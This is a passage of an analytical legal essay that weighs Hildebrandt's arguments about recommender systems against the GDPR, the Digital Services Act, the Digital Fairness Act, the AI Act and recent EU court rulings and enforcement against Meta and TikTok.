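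Asking users to consent or pay does make them notice that sharing data is a choice with consequences, as Hildebrandt wanted. But it also makes the free service depend on consent, which she had given as an example of undue influence. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a view closer to hers in April 2024, when it said that large platforms would in most cases not obtain valid consent by offering only those two options.

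### Stating what the ranking is for

Hildebrandt considers purpose limitation perhaps even more important than the legal basis. A controller must specify its purposes and may process only the data it needs for them. Consent is valid only for a specific purpose. So a company whose recommendations also serve its own revenue would have to say so, and people could foresee the bias.

Some illustrative numbers, which are not Hildebrandt's, show what such a statement would reveal. Suppose the app gives each video the score

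*s* = *i* + β*r*

where *i* is the viewer's predicted interest, *r* is the expected revenue in euros, and β is a weight the company picks. A bread video scores 0.6 for interest and earns nothing. A sponsored pan video scores 0.5 and earns €0.04. With β at 0, the bread video wins by 0.6 to 0.5. With β at 5, the pan video wins by 0.7 to 0.6. A privacy notice that says "we use your data to personalise your experience" would be true in both cases. On Hildebrandt's reading of the GDPR it would not be enough in the second, because the company is also using the viewer's data to earn money from the order of the list.

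One weakness in the argument is that the company chooses the purposes, and the broader the purpose, the more data it can claim to need. A platform that openly says it wants to maximise advertising revenue can argue that almost any record helps. Disclosure does not change β either, so if few people read the notice, the pan video stays on top. Purpose limitation tells people what they would be refusing, but they still need a real chance to refuse, so Hildebrandt cannot rank it very far above consent.

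The CJEU's *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2024) closes part of this gap. As 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* explains, data minimisation, the principle that a company may use only the data its purpose requires, prevents a platform from using all the personal data it has obtained, without restriction on time or type, for targeted advertising. This limit applies even if the company has described its purpose frankly, and whether or not anyone reads a notice, which supports Hildebrandt's emphasis on necessity. But the judges did not say how many months of data would be acceptable, and a platform could delete its older records and still use the rest to rank by revenue.

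The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. The judges held that this did not give Meta consent to use other data about his sexuality, gathered from outside sites and apps, to personalise adverts. Meta told the BBC that it does not use such sensitive data for that purpose (*Meta must limit data for personalised ads*).

### Sand in the machine

Many people know data protection law mainly from consent banners. The duty to ask before storing tracking cookies comes from an older law, the ePrivacy Directive, while the GDPR determines what counts as consent. Hildebrandt defends the banners because they are a nuisance. They interrupt the smooth interaction that companies use to influence people, and they remind everyone that sharing data has consequences. She writes that they "could be" an example of what the legal scholar Paul Ohm calls "desirable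 inefficiency".

One objection is that people dismiss consent banners without reading them. Midas Nouwens and colleagues, in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), examined banners from the five most popular suppliers on leading British websites. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements that the researchers drew from EU law. In a small field experiment, they found that removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. That effect seems large enough for companies to keep hiding the button, whatever nudges achieve in general.

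Hildebrandt could reply that these banners are no argument against the law because they break it. That is fair, but the law lets the company that profits from consent design the request, so banners like these are not very surprising. The extra effort also falls mostly on people who want to refuse. Even an honest banner is a poor reminder when someone sees dozens a week.

### When a ranking counts as a decision

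The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if the person explicitly consents, they are necessary for a contract, or the law authorises them with safeguards. In 2022 Hildebrandt noted that the EU's highest court had not yet ruled on this provision, and that a crucial question was what counts as a "decision" when a system takes many automated steps.

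SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores and passed them to lenders, who it argued made the decisions. The German court that referred the case to the CJEU thought this would leave a gap, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the lenders' decisions and the lenders could not explain how the scores were calculated. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the CJEU read the provision on automated decisions as a prohibition in principle, which applies without anyone having to invoke it.

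The ruling fits Hildebrandt's view that the important choices are often made before anything reaches the person concerned. The CJEU describes SCHUFA as assigning people to groups with comparable characteristics and assuming that they will behave like the others in their group. Collaborative filtering works in roughly the same way.

The ruling changes little for most feeds, however, because a pan video has no legal or similarly significant effect on anyone. A system that decides who sees a job advert or a loan offer might have such an effect. This considerably limits Hildebrandt's argument, since the strictest rule she cites probably doesn't cover the entertainment and social media feeds that worry her.

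Where the provision does apply, companies must give people meaningful information about the logic involved. In the CJEU's Austrian case, a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and cited trade secrecy. The court held that it had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted by the German blog datenschutz notizen. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests involved.

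The judgment also suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Černý, Němeček and colleagues show in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) that this is feasible for recommender systems. Their method searches for a small, plausible change to someone's record that would remove an item from their top five or ten recommendations, and a typical search took 11 seconds.

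The bread viewer might learn from such an explanation that the pan video would not have appeared if they had watched fewer bread videos. That would be true, but it would leave out the advertiser. The method varies the person's data while holding the company's weights fixed, so it cannot reveal β. Learning β would still require companies to state their purposes, as Hildebrandt demands.

### The digital omnibus

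In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the digital omnibus. Several of the changes would weaken the architecture Hildebrandt describes. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the changes.

The most far-reaching change concerns the definition of personal data. Information would count as personal data only for an organisation that is itself reasonably likely to be able to identify the person. An advertising intermediary that holds a device number and a browsing history, but no name, could then argue that the GDPR, including its rules on purpose and consent, does not apply to it. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to drop this change. The proposal would also make it easier to rely on legitimate interest when developing and running AI systems, and to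 justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made them.

The proposal is stricter with companies about banners. People could refuse with a single click, and a company would then have to wait six months before asking again. Later, browsers would send people's choices to websites automatically. This would remove much of the friction that Hildebrandt defends, but a binding, standing refusal would probably protect the bread viewer better than more reminders.

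## The Digital Services Act, consumer law and the AI Act

Weakening the GDPR would matter less if other laws covered the same issues. The DSA is the most obvious candidate because it regulates the ranking as well as the data behind it. Hildebrandt cited the draft DSA, and its article numbers have since changed.

| Subject | Draft article she cited | Final article | What the final text requires |
|---|---|---|---|
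| Explaining the ranking | 24a and 29 | 27 | All but the smallest platforms state their main ranking criteria |
| Feed without profiling | 29 | 38 | Very large platforms offer at least one such option |
| Advert archive | 30 | 39 | Very large platforms keep a public, searchable archive of adverts |
| Researchers' access | 31 | 40 | Very large platforms give approved researchers data on systemic risks |

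A very large platform is one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### The duty that dropped out

The slides for Hildebrandt's Hamburg lecture quote a draft of the Digital Services Act that is closer to her main concern than the final law is. Its Article 24a, which the European Parliament backed in January 2022, would have required platforms to disclose "what objectives the relevant system has been optimised for" and to explain the system's main criteria, the relative importance of each, and the role of users' behaviour.

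The final Article 27 omits the duty to disclose objectives. Platforms must state the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The role of behaviour remains only in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty of its own.

Suppose the bread-video app trains its system to keep people watching for as long as possible, because longer sessions mean more adverts. Under Article 27, it could list its criteria as the videos someone has watched, the accounts they follow and how recent each video is. That list would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell viewers that the system uses those criteria to keep them watching. The Parliament's version would have required the app to disclose that goal.

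The loss is smaller than it looks, though, because the draft protected trade secrets and a company could have described its objective as "showing you videos you enjoy". If expected revenue is one of the most significant criteria, Article 27 still seems to require the company to disclose that. Article 40 also lets the Commission and the national regulator demand an explanation of how a very large platform's recommender system works. Officials can therefore find out what a system optimises, but users must rely on what the company has to tell them under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle.

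### A feed without profiling

The draft of the Digital Services Act that Hildebrandt quotes was unclear about whether platforms had to offer a feed without profiling or only had to describe one if it existed. Article 38 of the final Act requires very large platforms to offer one.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took Meta to court over how Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling. The option was hard to find, and the apps kept returning people to the profiled feed. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to remember the user's choice, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The ruling came in summary proceedings, where judges give provisional decisions in urgent cases, and Meta said it would appeal.

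The case fits Hildebrandt's idea of a choice architecture very well. Meta's users had always formally had the option, and the court examined whether they could use it in practice. Bits of Freedom also got an answer far sooner, through summary proceedings, than the woman in the SCHUFA case did.

But a feed without profiling can still serve the company's interests. The bread app could put the same sponsored pan video at the top of every viewer's list. It could also rank videos by total clicks, which are no better a proxy for liking than a single viewer's clicks.

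### Profiling the profilers

Outsiders cannot check a company's account of its ranking just by reading it. Hildebrandt proposes counter-profiling, her term for studying from outside how a platform profiles people. In a 2009 report, she distinguished it from tools that depend on a company handing over information. Counter-profiling applies the company's own techniques to the company. For example, volunteers might install a browser plug-in that copies every advert they see, and researchers could compare thousands of these records to work out who gets which adverts.

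Hildebrandt gives two examples. The Ad Observatory at New York University collected political adverts from Facebook users who donated their data, and found that many were missing from the public library where Facebook was supposed to list them. Facebook threatened the researchers with legal action in 2020 and later closed their accounts. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, studied Instagram's feed with a plug-in installed by volunteers. In 2021 it announced that Facebook had threatened it too, and it stopped the project because it could not afford a legal battle. Facebook said the project broke its terms of service and the GDPR. Hildebrandt finds both claims doubtful, since the volunteers had agreed to take part and the software immediately deleted other people's content.

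Hildebrandt suspects that Facebook guards its targeting data partly because outsiders might discover how badly the targeting works. That is possible, but a company whose targeting worked extremely well would have just as much reason to keep its data secret.

Hildebrandt also explains why user settings cannot replace counter-profiling. A setting lets someone adjust their own feed without showing them whether the system does what the company claims, or what it does to everyone else. If the bread viewer turns off profiling, they may stop seeing pan videos, but they still won't know which political adverts the app shows their neighbours. Hildebrandt is concerned that targeting can distort public information even for people who have learned to resist it.

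The DSA partly helps here. It requires the advert archive to show who paid for each advert, the main targeting criteria and how many people the advert reached. AlgorithmWatch had campaigned for better research access, and the final Article 40 lets academics and researchers at non-profit organisations obtain data that are publicly accessible on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failures in its advert archive and its treatment of researchers. However, a personalised feed may not count as publicly accessible, so a project like AlgorithmWatch's may still have to rely on volunteers and risk being sued by the platform.

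### TikTok's "For You" feed

The Commission has since used similar methods itself. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA through the "rabbit hole effect" of its main feed. It explains in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

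The mechanism described in the press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), is close to Hildebrandt's account of proxies. According to the release, when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". The person may be watching because they are unhappy with their body.

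TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The findings are preliminary, so TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. If the Commission rules against TikTok, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that the investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is good evidence that counter-profiling is practical, at least for a public authority that a platform cannot deter with legal threats. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which suggests that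 it also takes the Goodhart effect seriously.

Officials told journalists that they were addressing a business model built on engagement, and that no EU regulator had directly challenged such a recommender system before. That slightly overstates the novelty, since in February the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) had already listed the "highly personalised recommender system" among TikTok's addictive features. The legal claim is also narrower than the officials' description suggests, because the DSA does not prohibit ranking by engagement. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create and to reduce them effectively, and the Commission accuses TikTok of doing neither properly.

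TikTok's own risk report gives some support to that accusation. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the company rated the remaining risk as "Medium" partly because of how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the feature meant to break up rabbit holes deals with videos that break no rule, so the removal figures cannot show whether it works. TikTok therefore used a poor proxy, the number of removals, to assess the harm from its use of another proxy. Isola adds that TikTok judged its user tools by how many people adopted them. The Commission says that one of these tools, the "not interested" button, stops having an effect after a while.

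The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what people say they want and less on signals such as viewing time. Hildebrandt would presumably welcome this change, although the Twitter audit showed that using stated preferences also has side effects. In September 2026 the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. A platform might satisfy that wording by adding one survey answer with a tiny weight.

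### Consumer law and "free" services

Hildebrandt's clearest statement on consumer law is in her 2018 essay *Primitives of Legal Protection in the Era of Data-Driven Platforms*. She argues that consumer law cannot make automated decisions contestable without data minimisation, purpose limitation and a right to a contestable justification, all of which come from outside consumer law.

A refused loan shows why. The lender may have made no misleading statement for the applicant to complain about. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know that the lender used only relevant data, and for the purpose it gave. They also need a reason they can dispute. An accurate description of how the score works would not be enough, because the lender could give one even if it had no right to make the decision.

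In a September 2022 lecture on private law, Hildebrandt asks what remains of a person's autonomy when a company they have a contract with has profiled them, what would justify trusting that company, and what people exchange for a service described as "free". The source is a set of slides, so these are questions for discussion more than a worked-out position.

EU law partly answers the question about exchange. Since 2022, consumers have had contractual rights over digital services even when they provide personal data instead of money. Under the directive that created those rights, however, personal data are not a commodity. The legislature thus recognised the exchange but declined to call it a sale. This is awkward but probably sensible, since a sale might imply that people can sign away a fundamental right.

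Since May 2022, consumer law has also required sites where people search for products from different sellers to state their main ranking criteria and the relative importance of each. Accepting payment for a higher position without clearly disclosing it is always an unfair practice. If a hotel had paid for room B to come first in the traveller's search, the site would have to say so. But both rules apply only when someone enters a search query. The bread viewer never searched for a pan, so they would have to rely on more general rules about hidden advertising. The Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest "gatekeeper" platforms, also constrains ranking, though Franck and Peitz conclude that it does not regulate the power to recommend as such.

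### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the main EU directive on unfair commercial practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act would ban every trader with an online interface from making that interface manipulative. The DSA's similar ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer law or the GDPR already covers. The Commission could enforce some of the new rules itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

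Many consumer rules protect people when they make a "transactional decision". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as such a decision, which confirms how lawyers had come to read the existing directive. This matters especially for free services, where someone who keeps scrolling because of a manipulative design would then clearly have a claim to protection, even if they never buy anything.

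The proposal does less about profiling. It would ban traders from targeting adverts at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, and from using sensitive data such as health or religion to target adverts at anyone. The DSA already bans both on online platforms. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on personalised advertising leaves it out. An advertiser could still use ordinary viewing data to find adults who are lonely or short of money.

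Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would let consumers turn off addictive features that encourage excessive spending (Xinhua, *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers*, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. Her objection fits Hildebrandt's view of user settings and the evidence on consent banners. Turning such features off by default would protect many more people than giving them a right to do so themselves.

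The Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the proposal, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

### What became of her expectations for the AI Act

Hildebrandt correctly expected most recommender systems to count as AI systems under the AI Act. The final definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, and it lists recommendations among those outputs. She also thought that even a spreadsheet might qualify if an authority used it to decide on social security benefits, but the final text excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people.

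She was more cautious about which recommenders would be high-risk, and said it would depend on their effects in areas such as employment, education and credit. She was largely right. The final list includes systems for placing targeted job adverts and assessing creditworthiness, but not social media recommender systems, although the Parliament had voted in 2023 to add those of very large platforms. The AI Act's strictest duties, such as those on training data, testing and human oversight, therefore do not apply to the systems her article mostly discusses. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions has much the same gap.

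Hildebrandt also thought that the ban on manipulative AI might one day apply to some recommenders. The ban has applied since February 2025 and is wider than the draft in one respect, because it covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones. But it applies only if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to a recital, common and lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves. Her warning that harm "may be hard to prove" still looks right, because a feed that makes millions of people slightly angrier may not significantly harm any one of them.

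The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit. As a result, there has been hardly any enforcement to test her prediction that the AI Act would favour "resilient, robust, reliable and responsible" systems.

She expected more from liability, and thought a revised Product Liability Directive might make providers of high-risk recommenders strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. The EU adopted the revised directive in 2024. It goes further than she predicted in one way, by treating all software as a product, whatever its risk category. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question, courts will presume that it was defective.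 This would help someone injured by a system whose safety paperwork was "fake news", as Hildebrandt put it.

However, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal files. A teenager who developed an eating disorder might have a claim if they could show that a defect in the feed caused it. Product liability law does not recognise a gradual change in someone's tastes or political views as damage, though this is the harm at the centre of Hildebrandt's argument.

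### Outputs and objectives

Paddy Leerssen, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, criticised the DSA's approach in a 2022 essay on "algorithm centrism". He argues that rules focused on algorithms miss the inputs and outputs of a recommender system. The same ranking formula produces different feeds when people post different things or respond to them differently, so the public learns little from a list of parameters about what a platform promotes.

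This is a strong objection to Article 27, and the TikTok investigation supports it, since officials could study the feed's effects without the exact algorithm. It applies only partly to Hildebrandt. She puts most of her hope in rules that change how developers design systems, but counter-profiling is a way of studying outputs, and the Goodhart effect concerns inputs, because it is about how people change their behaviour. Her account would be stronger if she had connected these ideas more closely to her legal proposals. A duty to publish what a platform recommended most often, and to whom, would serve her purposes better than another duty to describe parameters.

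Laurens Naudts, Natali Helberger and colleagues make a different criticism in *A Right to Constructive Optimization* (2025). They argue that users need a say in what recommender systems optimise. Choosing between a profiled feed and an unprofiled one doesn't give them that say, because the platform has already decided what each feed is for.

Hildebrandt makes a similar call for participation, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, but she treats it mainly as a result that good legal constraints, such as those in the GDPR, will encourage. Naudts and colleagues want to make it a right. Their position seems more realistic, because a company can obey every limit on data and still choose its objectives alone. Nothing in Hildebrandt's account of perverse incentives suggests that a company would invite users to change a profitable objective.

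A right to take part would still need a procedure. If the bread app asked its users how much weight to give revenue, most would probably say none, and the app would then have to charge them or close. If it asked what to optimise instead, experienced bakers might want difficult recipes and beginners easy ones. Separate feeds could settle that disagreement, but they couldn't settle a disagreement about whether political posts should reach people who would rather avoid them, because each person's answer affects what others can say and to whom.
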